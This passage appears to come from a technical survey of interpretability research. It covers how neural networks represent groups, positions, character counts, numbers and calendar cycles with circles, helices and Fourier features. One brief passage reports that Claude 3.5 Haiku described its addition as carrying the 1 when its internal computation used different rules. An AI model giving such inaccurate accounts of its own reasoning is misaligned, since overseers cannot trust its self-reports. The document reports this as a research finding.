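- Training first changes only the direction of each neuron's weights, with their overall size fixed. A later stage increases the size of the outputs.

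Under the approximate loss, each neuron learns independently of the others. Its weights change to increase the trace of the product of its three matrices, which the paper calls an energy. A simple case shows why this favours rank one. Suppose the three matrices are identical and diagonal, with entries s₁, s₂ and so on. Because the size of the weights is fixed, the squares of the entries add up to 1, while the energy is the sum of their cubes. The energy is 1 if only one entry is non-zero, which makes the matrices rank one, but falls to 0.71 if there are two equal non-zero entries of 0.71 each.

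An equal split is a balance point, but any small difference between the entries grows. The proof classifies all the balance points and shows that a random start almost never leads to any except those with one representation and rank one.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Group Representations* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a plain-language account of the theorem, illustrates it with a group of 21 elements. Each element is a pair of numbers, the first modulo 7 and the second modulo 3. Combining (a, b) with (a′, b′) gives (a + 2ᵇa′, b + b′). Combining (1, 1) with (1, 0) therefore gives (3, 1), but the opposite order gives (2, 1). The group has three one-dimensional and two three-dimensional irreducible representations.

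A network with 512 neurons learned all 441 pairs. Each neuron converged to one representation and its conjugate. To measure rank, He and colleagues divided the second-largest singular value of each surviving matrix by the largest, which gives zero for a matrix of rank one. The ratio fell from near 1 to near 0 during training.

The theorem is strong evidence that theory can predict which mathematics an interpreter needs, provided the interpreter knows the group. But it describes where an approximate training path ends up, and that path is provably close to the true one only for a limited time. Also, for groups in which order matters, the proof covers individual neurons but not whether their combined answer is right, which the researchers checked only by experiment.

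The theorem also doesn't predict the vector sets, because it doesn't determine how the directions of different neurons are related. Wu and colleagues had already observed the rank-one alignment in ReLU networks, although the paper describes it as new.

### Long chains of shuffles

In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) ask how networks combine a whole chain of group elements. They first consider a network with one hidden layer that starts with weights near zero and learns all chains of k elements. Under some simplifying assumptions, the network learns one irreducible representation at a time.

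With one-hot inputs, the network learns smaller representations first. The order depends on a quantity inversely proportional to n^((k−1)/2), where n is the dimension of a real representation and k is the number of elements being composed. For shuffles of three cards, this quantity is only about 1.4 times larger for the sign representation than for the two-dimensional one when k is two, but about 23 times larger when k is ten. The small gap for two shuffles may be why Chughtai and colleagues, who trained on pairs, found no strict order.

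The squaring networks of He and colleagues did the opposite and learned larger representations more often. This happened because random starting weights of fixed total size gave larger matrices a larger share of that total. The group alone determines which representations are possible, but which ones a network learns also depends on how training begins.

A single hidden layer handles long chains inefficiently. Each neuron raises a sum of inputs to a power, which produces the product of all k inputs along with many unwanted terms. For two inputs, two neurons can cancel the unwanted terms, since (u + v)² − (u − v)² = 4uv. For k inputs, the number of neurons needed grows like 2ᵏ. For addition modulo 7, the formula in the paper gives 18 neurons for two numbers, 288 for five and 16,896 for ten.

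Recurrent networks avoid this growth by taking in one element at a time and carrying a running result. Shuffles must stay in order, but we can group them as we like, so a network can combine the first two, then combine the result with the third, and so on. Marchetti and colleagues construct such a network with a width of order |G|^(3/2), however long the chain. It needs a number of neurons proportional to the sum of n³ over the dimensions n of the representations. The squares n² add up to |G|, so no n exceeds √|G|, and the sum of cubes can't exceed |G| × √|G| = |G|^(3/2).

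They built this network by hand, so it proves that an efficient solution exists but not that training finds it. They also trained recurrent networks on pairs of clocks. These networks learned representations one at a time, and their recurrent weights mostly kept different representations separate, as in the hand-built network. But order doesn't matter for pairs of clocks, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about shuffles.

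Networks with more layers can combine neighbouring elements in parallel. They can reduce eight shuffles to four, then two, then one, in three rounds instead of seven sequential steps. According to earlier work by Liu and colleagues, described by Marchetti and colleagues, transformers can also work this way, and for some groups they need only a fixed number of layers if they are wide enough.

Shuffling three cards shows how such a shortcut could work. Every shuffle is a rotation of the triangle, or a flip followed by a rotation, and a flip reverses the effect of all the rotations before it. We can therefore reduce a chain of any length to two sums. We count the flips modulo 2, and we add up the rotations modulo 3, with a minus sign for each rotation followed by an odd number of flips.

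The fixed-depth shortcut works only for groups that break down into stages in which order doesn't matter. The shuffles of five or more cards don't break down this way, so the shortcut doesn't cover them. Researchers don't yet know whether training leads transformers to use such shortcuts, combine operations in pairs, or work through the chain step by step.

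## Reading how language models keep track of position

The meaning of a sentence depends on the order of its words, just as the result of a chain of shuffles depends on the order of the shuffles. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, and attention that compares only content gives each word the same score wherever it appears. Engineers therefore give most transformers information about position. In some models they fix the mathematics of position in advance, while in others the network learns it during training. If engineers built in a rotation, its presence isn't evidence of which methods training tends to produce, but we can still learn how the network uses it.

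### Rotations that engineers built in

Most current language models use rotary position encoding, or RoPE. In each attention head, every token has two lists of numbers, a query and a key. The head scores an earlier token by multiplying the current token's query by the earlier token's key, place by place, and adding up the products. RoPE changes this calculation in three steps:

1. Split each query and key into pairs of numbers, and treat each pair as an arrow in a plane.
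2. Rotate the query's arrow by i × θ and the key's arrow by j × θ, where i and j are the two tokens' positions and θ is a fixed angle.
3. Multiply and add as before. For two arrows, this gives the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them.

If the angle between the arrows was φ before the rotation, it is now φ + (i − j)θ. The pair therefore contributes

|q| · |k| · cos(φ + (i − j)θ)

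to the score, and the positions matter only through the distance i − j. Suppose θ is 30°, one hour on a clock, and both arrows start at 12 o'clock. A query at position 9 and a key at position 5 end up at 9 and 5 o'clock, four hours apart. At positions 109 and 105 they end up at 1 and 9 o'clock, which are also four hours apart, so the score is the same.

Each pair has its own angle. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdaRoPE*, give the usual formula as θ = b^(−2f/d) radians, where f numbers the pairs from 0, d is the size of the head and b is typically 10,000. A head with 128 dimensions has 64 pairs, and each takes about 15% longer to complete a turn than the one before:

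| Pair | Rotation per token | Tokens per full turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57° | 6.3 |
| 16 | 5.7° | 63 |
| 32 | 0.57° | 628 |
| 48 | 0.057° | 6,283 |
| 63 | 0.0066° | about 54,000 |

Training still determines the lengths of the arrows and the angle φ. A head can favour the previous token if φ is −θ in each pair, because the cosine then peaks at a distance of 1. In the fastest pair, the cosine falls from 1 for the previous token to 0.54 for the token before it. But this pair turns so quickly that the cosine is back up to 0.9998 for the token 44 places before the previous token. Slower pairs break such near-ties, just as additional frequencies pick out one answer in modular addition.

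The slowest pair's contribution barely changes with distance. If its arrows line up at distance 0, the cosine is still 0.993 at a distance of 1,000 tokens, so the contribution depends almost entirely on the lengths and φ, which come from the tokens' content. The formula alone gives us a reason to expect heads to use fast pairs for position and slow pairs for content.

*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) shows that RoPE need not make attention fade with distance, contrary to a common explanation of it. Scores don't fade on average if the queries and keys are random, and it is possible to choose queries and keys so that the score peaks at any given distance.

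A post on trading firm Jane Street's blog works out which alternatives to RoPE are possible. It assumes that the encoding multiplies queries and keys by matrices, that only relative position matters, and that the matrices change smoothly with distance. A shift by s followed by a shift by t must then equal a shift by s + t. Matrices with this property form a one-parameter group, a continuous version of the turns of a clock. They can produce only rotations, exponential growth or decay, terms that grow like powers of the distance, and combinations of these. Someone who has learned group theory to read clock arithmetic therefore already knows the mathematics needed for RoPE.

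### Which frequencies heads use for position and for content

*Round and Round We Go!* found heads in Google's Gemma 7B that use high frequencies to attend by position and low ones to attend by content. This was the first evidence for a division of labour. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) made the distinction precise in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*. If we swap two earlier tokens, the scores stay with the positions in a positional head but move with the tokens in a symbolic head. They proved that a head can do both only if it gives all earlier tokens the same score.

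A test of a small Gemma 2 model on 256 statements about which person likes which colour measured each frequency separately. Low frequencies behaved symbolically and moderately high ones positionally. The very highest met both definitions, so on this task they spread attention almost evenly and helped with neither job. Models from the Qwen 2 and Llama 3 families showed a similar correspondence between frequency and behaviour.

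Urrutia and colleagues trained one-head transformers with a single frequency to test whether frequency limits what a head can do. Networks with too low a frequency failed to return the symbol at a stated position, and those with too high a frequency failed to look up the value attached to a symbol. A third task, finding the last occurrence of a repeated symbol, requires the head to use both content and position. A single frequency was not enough for this task, but a head with one unrotated pair and one moderately slow pair learned it.

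The frequency a head needs also depends on how wide a range of positions it has to cover. In *AdaRoPE*, a one-head network learned to report whether a marked token lay inside a window, and it used lower frequencies when the window was wider. Fourier analysis predicts this, because a wide bump is made up of lower frequencies than a narrow one.

Removing frequencies from large models gives more direct evidence. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) studied heads that always attend a fixed distance back. Zeroing some of the medium or high frequencies substantially weakened this pattern. *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) removed one frequency at a time from Qwen3-4B. Heads that mainly retrieve content depended most on the lowest frequencies, while other heads often depended on a middle band and all higher frequencies. The paper notes that this result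 alone does not prove that these other heads track position.

A few pairs can be enough to find much of the relevant content. In *FASA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used only the best 8 of the 64 pairs in each head to predict which 64 tokens the full head scores highest. Of the predicted tokens, 43% were correct, compared with 2% for random guesses. The best pairs for one dataset overlapped by more than 70% with those for another, so a head's useful frequencies depend only partly on the task.

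These patterns are specific to RoPE. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) compared previous-token heads, which attend mainly to the token just before the current one, in seven models. These heads typically ranked in the top fifth of all heads on one measure of their weights in models with RoPE, but in the bottom quarter in models with learned position vectors or a fixed penalty for distance. An interpreter who learned to recognise these heads by this measure in one kind of model would miss them in the other.

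### The helix in GPT-2

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding instead of using a built-in rotation. It has 1,024 of these vectors, one for each position in the longest text it can read. In 2023, a researcher plotted the vectors of the smallest GPT-2 along their first three principal components, which hold about 90% of the variance, and found a helix. Seven of the eight other GPT-2 versions compared also had a clear helix.

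Principal components can create false waves from any smooth curve, so the picture didn't show that the network uses a helix. A follow-up study later that year tested whether previous-token heads look up the neighbouring point on the curve. The researcher averaged the position vectors in groups of ten, so that all ten positions in a group had the same vector. GPT-2's predictions hardly changed, and its main previous-token heads still attended to the previous token. They could not have done this by looking up neighbouring points among the original vectors.

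The follow-up traced the missing information to a basic rule of these models: a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Early heads that spread their attention over everything so far can therefore leave a rough record of how far the text has run. This record forms a second helix, in nearly the same three dimensions as the first but with a different shape. The early previous-token heads appear to use it as follows:

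1. Give later positions higher scores. Around position 50, the scores for 47, 48, 49 and 50 might be 7, 8, 9 and 10.
2. Lower the score of any token that matches the current one. If this takes 5 off position 50, its score falls from 10 to 5.
3. Block all positions after 50, as the model always does. Position 49 now has the highest score.

The second step also explains why these heads make mistakes when the same token appears twice in a row. Averaging the second set of vectors in groups of ten badly disrupted the early heads, which is evidence that they use these vectors. The averaging did little harm to the sharpest previous-token head, which is in a later layer and seems to gather signals from the early heads. The researcher needed principal components and the slope of a curve to read this mechanism, but no Fourier transform.

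Not every network learns a helix. In *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, Luo and Love (2025) measured the similarity between learned position vectors in several families of models. Their measure compares whole vectors, so it avoids the distortions of a plot of principal components. In all sizes of GPT-2, the similarity rose and fell periodically with distance. The same was true of the 350-million-parameter version of Meta's OPT, but not of smaller or larger versions. In Galactica, a family trained on scientific papers, the smaller models had the periodic pattern, while the largest had close to a simple decline. Models with GPT-2's design that were trained on computer code or neuroscience articles had yet other patterns. Luo and Love could not say whether the periodic patterns help the networks or are a by-product of training.

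### Counting characters without seeing them

Some tasks require positional information that isn't built into the model. Many documents break their lines at a fixed width, so a model that predicts the next token has to predict the breaks. Suppose the limit is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum", which takes up ten characters with its space and full stop. The word doesn't fit, so a line break comes next. But the model receives tokens, not characters, and the limit isn't given in the input.

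*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps track of its position in a line of text. The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model usually predicted the line breaks correctly at every width.

The character count begins in the first layer. Several attention heads attend to the last line break while the line is short. After a certain number of tokens, which differs between heads, each head spreads its attention over the most recent tokens instead. Together, the heads' outputs estimate the character count as the number of tokens in the line times an average token length of about four characters, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. Five heads together predict the count with an R-squared of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

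To see how the model stores the count, Gurnee and colleagues averaged its internal states for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance in these averages. The 150 averages lay along a twisting curve that looked like a helix in the first three components. Such a curve is a one-dimensional manifold, since a single number, the count, determines where a point lies on it.

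A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart without going far from the centre. A straight line would be simpler, but 150 counts on it must either crowd together, so that noise makes neighbours hard to tell apart, or stretch over a huge range of lengths. Such a range is impractical because a transformer repeatedly rescales its internal states to similar lengths. A linear formula does predict the count with an R-squared of 0.985, but the researchers did not take this as proof that the counts lie on a line.

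### Why the curve ripples

We might expect counts that are further apart on this curve to be less alike. In fact, similarity falls below zero as the distance grows, then rises above zero again. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* explains these ripples with Fourier analysis:

1. An ideal code would make each count similar to its neighbours and unrelated to the rest. With 150 dimensions this is easy.
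2. If the counts lie on a circle, the similarity between two of them depends only on their distance, so a sum of waves describes it.
3. Squeezing the code into a few dimensions means keeping only the strongest waves. Each wave other than the constant needs two dimensions, one for its cosine and one for its sine.
4. A few waves cannot add up to a narrow peak that stays flat elsewhere, so the sum overshoots and rebounds.

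A simplified version in five dimensions keeps the constant and frequencies 1 and 2, all with equal strength. The similarity of two points separated by an angle t is then (1 + 2 cos t + 2 cos 2t)/5. This is 1 at 0°, 0 at 72°, −0.2 at 90° and 0.2 at 180°, so opposite points on the circle are more alike than points a quarter-turn apart.

The ripples need not come from anything specific to language. In a simulation, Gurnee and colleagues placed 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, made each attract its nearest neighbours in the sequence and repel all others, and obtained a similar curve. The explanation also implies that ripples should be stronger when the count is sharper. In Haiku, the count became sharper and the ripples stronger over the first four layers.

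These points don't show that the ripples themselves are useful. The ripples may just be a side effect of fitting many distinct counts into a small space. Character counts don't wrap around, though someone who knew only the helix might look for a cyclic calculation, as in clock arithmetic.

### Rotating one count to meet another

The model also counts the characters between line breaks and stores this line width on a second curve. Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads" that compare the width with the current count. Their weights rotate one curve relative to the other, so that a count of 45, for example, lines up with a width of 50. The heads then attend strongly to the previous line break when the end of the line is near, whatever the width.

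For a single wave, the score is the cosine of the difference between two numbers plus an offset, as in RoPE. Engineers supply the rotation in RoPE, while training produced both the curves and the weights that rotate them here. Before the rotation, the directions for a count and the equal width have a similarity of at most about 0.25. After a boundary head's weights rotate them, the similarity is close to 1 for a width slightly larger than the count. The weights of a random head in the same layer produced almost no such pattern.

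The comparison requires a curve because, on a straight line, multiplying a count by a width gives a number that keeps growing, with no peak where the two nearly match. A single matrix must also be able to slide all the points along the curve by the same amount. A curve made of waves allows this because shifting a wave only rotates its cosine and sine. An interpreter therefore needs Fourier analysis to explain the shifts as well as the ripples.

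One boundary head is not enough to estimate the number of characters remaining, because its output is almost the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Other heads have different offsets, and the sum of the heads' outputs has distinct values over the whole range. Two principal components capture 92% of the variance in the resulting estimate.

Near the end of the network, this estimate and the length of the likely next word lie in nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can then separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, the boundary ranked a place that needed a line break above one that didn't 91% of the time. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles next words of more than one token.

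### Interventions on the character count

Gurnee and colleagues tested the reading by changing the model's internal states:

- They deleted the directions that hold the count. Predictions became much worse where a line break came next but hardly changed elsewhere. Deleting random directions served as the comparison.
- They replaced the average state for the true count, 42 in the "aluminum" example, with the average for another count. Doing this within only six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.
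- They repeated both tests on the two-dimensional estimate of characters remaining, with similar results.

The second test is the most informative, because moving the state to a chosen point on the curve changes the output as the reading predicts. It shows that the model uses a state's location among these points, but not that it depends on the exact path between them or on the ripples. The main evidence for the rotation is the alignment in the boundary heads' weights.

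The researchers also used their reading of the model to design an input that would make it predict wrongly. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in lists of changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" text, without changing the line's length, drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of the next one. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had only a moderate effect. The most disruptive were mainly strings common in code, and strings that drew more attention away tended to disrupt the prediction more.

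The researchers' first attempts to fit formulas to the model's internal states failed because they didn't know that the model keeps the count and the line width separate, or that it stores the width only at line breaks. They then ran an automatic search for recurring patterns of activity and found ten, each active over a different range of counts. With these patterns, they could work out which averages to plot to study the geometry.

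### A test of the same shape in Llama

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) looked for the same curve in Llama-3.1-8B, a model whose weights anyone can download. At layer 5, three principal components captured 96.8% of the variance in the average states for counts from 1 to 150. Two of them traced a rotation, while the third rose almost steadily. Deleting the three components raised the model's average error at a width of 150 from 7.6 characters to 22.5. Deleting three random directions had no such effect, so the model depends on the space in which the curve lies.

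The evidence for the helix itself is weaker. The curve takes about 155 characters to complete a turn, so it makes only one turn in the range plotted. Smoothness alone could produce that shape. When Todd and colleagues extended the range to 300 characters, the curve did not make a second turn in these dimensions. An ideal helix accounted for 69% of the variance in individual states for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% for counts up to 300.

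They also built a separate set of three directions to match an ideal helix: a cosine of the count, a sine of the count and the count itself. Deleting these directions had little effect at widths up to 150 but increased the error on longer lines. They then copied the cleaner helix from a version with extra training into the original model. This reduced the average error over widths up to 300 from 13.5 to only 12.9 characters.

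Training the model to form a better helix worked much better than copying one in. This training used no signal from the model's predictions, yet it reduced the average error to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks. Todd and colleagues regard this as support for the earlier account of the mechanism. But training the same layer to represent the count as a plain number gave an error of 7.9, so most of the improvement doesn't require a helix. Training the model to form an ideal helix in the three principal components gave an error of 13.2, almost as high as without extra training, while using three random directions gave 10.6. Imposing the ideal shape therefore works poorly in the components that the model depends on most, which suggests that the model's own use of them is less regular than the plotted helix.

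## Reading numbers, weekdays and months in language models

Besides counting characters, language models have to add the numbers they read and work out dates and times. They might do this as the small networks do, by placing each number on circles and rotating. Ordinary addition and calendar questions show how far this idea, and the mathematics behind it, applies to models trained on text.

### A straight line plus four circles

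In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three models with six to eight billion weights. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. All three read each number from 0 to 99 as a single token, as the small networks do.

Most of the analysis concerns GPT-J, which has the simplest neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark passed 360 numbers through its first layer and applied the discrete Fourier transform to the resulting states. Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out, meaning waves that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps. The peak at period 2 disappeared when they used 361 numbers, because no wave in the transform then has exactly that period. For numbers up to 99, the first principal component was close to a straight line.

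They therefore described the state for a number a as a generalised helix:

state(a) ≈ C × (a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100))

The bracket contains a itself, plus a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C sets the direction and strength of each of these nine functions. With one circle instead of four, this would be an ordinary helix. The number 37 is halfway around the period-2 circle, two fifths of the way around the period-5 circle, seven tenths of the way around the period-10 circle, and 37 hundredths of the way around the period-100 circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the period 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10.

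To fit C, they reduced the states at each layer to 100 principal components, found the best coefficients by linear regression, and converted the result back to full size. They then tested whether GPT-J uses what the helix captures. They ran the model on one sum, changed the first number, and replaced the state for the new number with a fitted state for the old one. If the fit contains what addition needs, the logit for the old answer should rise. These are the rises at the best layer:

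| Replacement for the state | Rise in the logit |
|---|---|
| The true state | 8.34 |
| Helix with nine functions | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

Nine principal components capture at least as much variance as the helix, so the helix's larger effect means it captures the variation that matters for addition. Most of that effect comes from the circles. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit any data.

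The helix had a smaller effect than the nine principal components on some other tasks, namely dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. GPT-J's states therefore seem to contain some information about numbers that the formula misses.

### How much of the rotation has been found

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds with a form of the clock algorithm:

1. Represent a and b as helices at their own tokens.
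2. Copy both helices to the last token. A few attention heads do this, mostly in layers 9 to 14.
3. Turn them into a helix for a + b, in the neurons of layers 14 to 18.
4. Convert that helix into logits, in the neurons of layers 19 to 27.

For 37 + 48, the period-10 circle gives 7 + 8 = 15, which is the same point as 5, and the period-100 circle gives 85. All four periods divide 100, so 30 and 130 are at the same point on every circle and differ only along the line.

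Good evidence supports this outline. At some layers, a helix for a + b replaced the last token's state better than 27 principal components did. The totals entering the most important neurons followed waves in a, b and a + b. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced these totals with fitted waves, the neurons kept about 75% of their performance.

The evidence is weakest for the third step. Kantamneni and Tegmark know roughly what enters these layers and what leaves them, but could not isolate the calculation in between. They suspect that the model multiplies sines and cosines, but the pizza algorithm produces a similar output without multiplying, so these results don't show that the model uses the clock algorithm in the strict sense. The helix for a + b also had less effect in Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, and they think Llama probably uses a modified method.

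The reading helps explain GPT-J's mistakes. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were too low by 10 and 27.9% were too high by 10. Two answers that differ by 10 fall at the same point on three of the four circles. On the fourth they are 36° apart, and the cosine of 36° is 0.81, so a score built from cosines barely distinguishes them. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10, which is evidence against another natural explanation, that the model fails to carry a 1.

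Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested why a model might use circles instead of a line. A straight line fits GPT-J's number states with an R-squared of 0.997. But for sums below 100, adding along that line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. Neighbouring numbers on a line are easily confused, as with character counts.

### Many rough rules

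Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had reached a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They describe arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", a large set of rough rules in individual neurons rather than a single algorithm. For example, one neuron in layer 30 most strongly promotes the answers 5, 005 and 05. The paper assigns it two rules, one about the result's range and one about its digit pattern.

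Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku also seems to combine rules. When it adds 36 and 59, one set of internal features estimates that the sum is near 92. Another set represents the rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model can find the correct sum even though its estimate is off by 3. The last-digit rule also helps the model predict the year of a journal volume from the volume number, and replacing "6 plus 9" with "9 plus 9" changed one prediction from 1995 to 1998. But when asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described carrying the 1, the method taught in school.

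Tianyi Zhou and colleagues found a similar split between size and remainder in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), but described it with waves. Low-frequency waves approximate the size of the answer, and high-frequency waves determine remainders, such as whether the answer is odd or even. In their account, neurons mainly handle size and attention mainly handles remainders. In GPT-J, by contrast, attention mostly moves the numbers to where the neurons can combine them.

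Rules such as "6 plus 9 ends in 5" always give the same answer as the period-10 circle. On that circle, 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°, which add up to a full turn plus 180°, where 5 is. The rules need a separate entry for each of the 55 possible pairs of digits, while a rotation handles every pair with one formula. To decide between them, we would have to know how the neurons combine the digits, a step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. They allow that a model may use the clock alongside other methods.

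### Fourier peaks without readable remainders

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compares number embeddings in eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all eight. Shared training text can explain much of this agreement, so it doesn't by itself show that the models also share a method of calculation.

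*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model examined, and in older word embeddings not designed for arithmetic. The same peaks appear in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

Fu and colleagues then trained several networks on the same 10 billion tokens of web text and tested whether a linear classifier could read remainders from the embeddings. They scored it on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. For remainders modulo 10, which are last digits, a transformer scored 85, meaning the classifier was right about 87% of the time. An LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, scored about 0, although its waves at period 10 were stronger than the transformer's. Its embeddings varied so much among numbers with the same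 last digit that the ten groups overlapped.

A simple formula from their proof shows how this can happen. Give each number from 0 to 999 a single coordinate:

e(n) = A × (last digit of n) + B × (n without its last digit)

With A = 1 and B = 0.01, the number 37 becomes 7 + 0.03 = 7.03. All numbers that end in 7 then lie between 7 and 7.99, so nine cuts along the line separate the ten last digits. With A = 1 and B = 10, the formula returns 37. The last digits then cycle repeatedly from 0 to 9 along the line, and nine cuts can sort at most 10.9% of the numbers correctly by last digit. The waves that repeat every ten numbers have the same total strength in both cases, because that strength depends only on A.

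A linear classifier can beat guessing only if these waves have some strength, but that strength doesn't guarantee that it will. The proof doesn't require the waves to form visible peaks, and in the second case they don't stand out from their neighbours. The LSTM is therefore the more useful warning, because its peaks are easy to see.

When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random one, keeping only how common each number was, the peaks remained but the transformer's score fell to chance. When they moved realistic runs of numbers into unrelated texts, the score for last digits fell from 85 to 29. Much of the information about remainders therefore comes from the words around a number.

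Large models pass the test easily for 2, 5 and 10, but not always for other moduli:

| Model | Mod 2 | Mod 3 | Mod 5 | Mod 7 | Mod 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest version | 99.4 | −3.5 | 98.5 | −9.4 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | −10.2 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 84.4 | 99.9 |

Training only on arithmetic can also produce these periods, depending on how the model splits numbers into tokens. If long numbers are split into three-digit tokens, each token of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, and the network learns clean remainders for 2, 5 and 10. If every number fits in one token, what the network learns depends on the random start and the training method. Networks that added in base 15 learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15, while those that added in base 16 learned none. Fu and colleagues point out that 10 and 15 split into smaller factors with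 no common divisor above 1, as the Chinese Remainder Theorem requires, while 16 does not. This doesn't fully explain the result, since numbers in base 16 are still odd or even.

Even if we can read a remainder from a language model, that doesn't show that the model calculates with it. In the small modular-addition networks, deleting waves from the logits gave stronger evidence of what the networks used than any spectrum did.

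### Weekdays and months on circles

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Joshua Engels and colleagues found circles for weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They also concluded that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to add days and months. A circle of twelve months seems well suited to addition modulo 12.

They also reported that the weekday circle represents time as continuous, so a time late in the day shifts the state towards the next day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with sentences that gave a time and a day. Clock times moved a day's state by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much as clock times did.

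Gupta and colleagues then pushed the state for a weekday towards the next day and asked the model to predict an hour. This push along the circle had almost no effect. An equally large push in another direction, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. When they moved the state around the circle at an early layer, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between. States from ordinary web text also clustered at the seven days. The circle records the order of the days, but the model doesn't seem to use the positions between them.

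### Six months after August

A model could find the month six months after August in two ways. It could start at August on a circle of twelve months and rotate half a turn to February. Or it could treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the second method.

They asked the model questions about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, along with ordinary sums. For steps of up to one full cycle, it answered 82% of the month questions correctly, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions. Most of the errors occurred when the answer passed the end of the cycle. When they included steps of up to two cycles, the model answered every month question correctly if the sum was at most 12, but only 55% if it was larger. A rotation would treat "four months after January"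 and "four months after November" alike, so this difference in accuracy is a first sign that the model uses a method other than rotation.

To find where the calculation happens, Feucht and colleagues searched for small sets of directions in the model's states that hold the starting month, the number of months to add, or the answer. They tested each set by copying its contents from one question to another. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December.

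Just before the neurons of layer 18, copying the starting month worked 93% of the time and copying the number of months worked 98% of the time. After those neurons, copying the starting month mostly failed, but copying the answer worked 85% of the time. The same change happened at that layer for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. The circle of months was present at the word "August" throughout the network. At the last token, where the model combines the two inputs, a circle for the answer appeared only in layers 22 to 25, well after the calculation.

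Copying between different tasks gave the most direct evidence:

- **From sums to months.** Copying from "6+8=" into a month question should produce February. At layer 18 this worked about as often as the model normally answers month questions with sums in the same range. Across months, weekdays and hours, such copying worked at least 40% of the time.
- **From months to sums.** Copying from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum should produce 14. More than 60% of such copies gave the expected sum or that sum plus 100, and none gave a month.

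Feucht and colleagues searched for the directions in each task separately, so the search method did not guarantee these results. The second test also shows that the model does not represent the sum as a position on a circle of twelve at this point. Sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September, so they would share a position on such a circle, but copying them produced different numbers.

The test can locate some of the model's errors. Twenty months after October is June, because 10 + 20 = 30 and 30 − 24 = 6. When the model got month questions like this one wrong, copying into a sum still revealed the correct total in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total to a month.

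### The same circles as for ordinary numbers

The sum at layer 18 lies on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Feucht and colleagues found them by fitting waves to states from ordinary sums, and the same waves appeared in the calendar tasks. For 8 + 6, the shorter periods give:

| Period | Place of 8 | Place of 6 | Place of the sum | Sums up to 36 at that place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
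| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | all even numbers |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4, 9, 14, 19, 24, 29, 34 |
| 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 4, 14, 24, 34 |
| 20 | 8 | 6 | 14 | 14, 34 |

The period-50 circle separates 14 from 34, though the evidence for the longer periods is weaker than for 2, 5 and 10 in the month task. No circle separates 14 from 114, because all six periods divide 100. This may be why copied sums were sometimes 100 too high. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs to represent hundreds in calendar questions.

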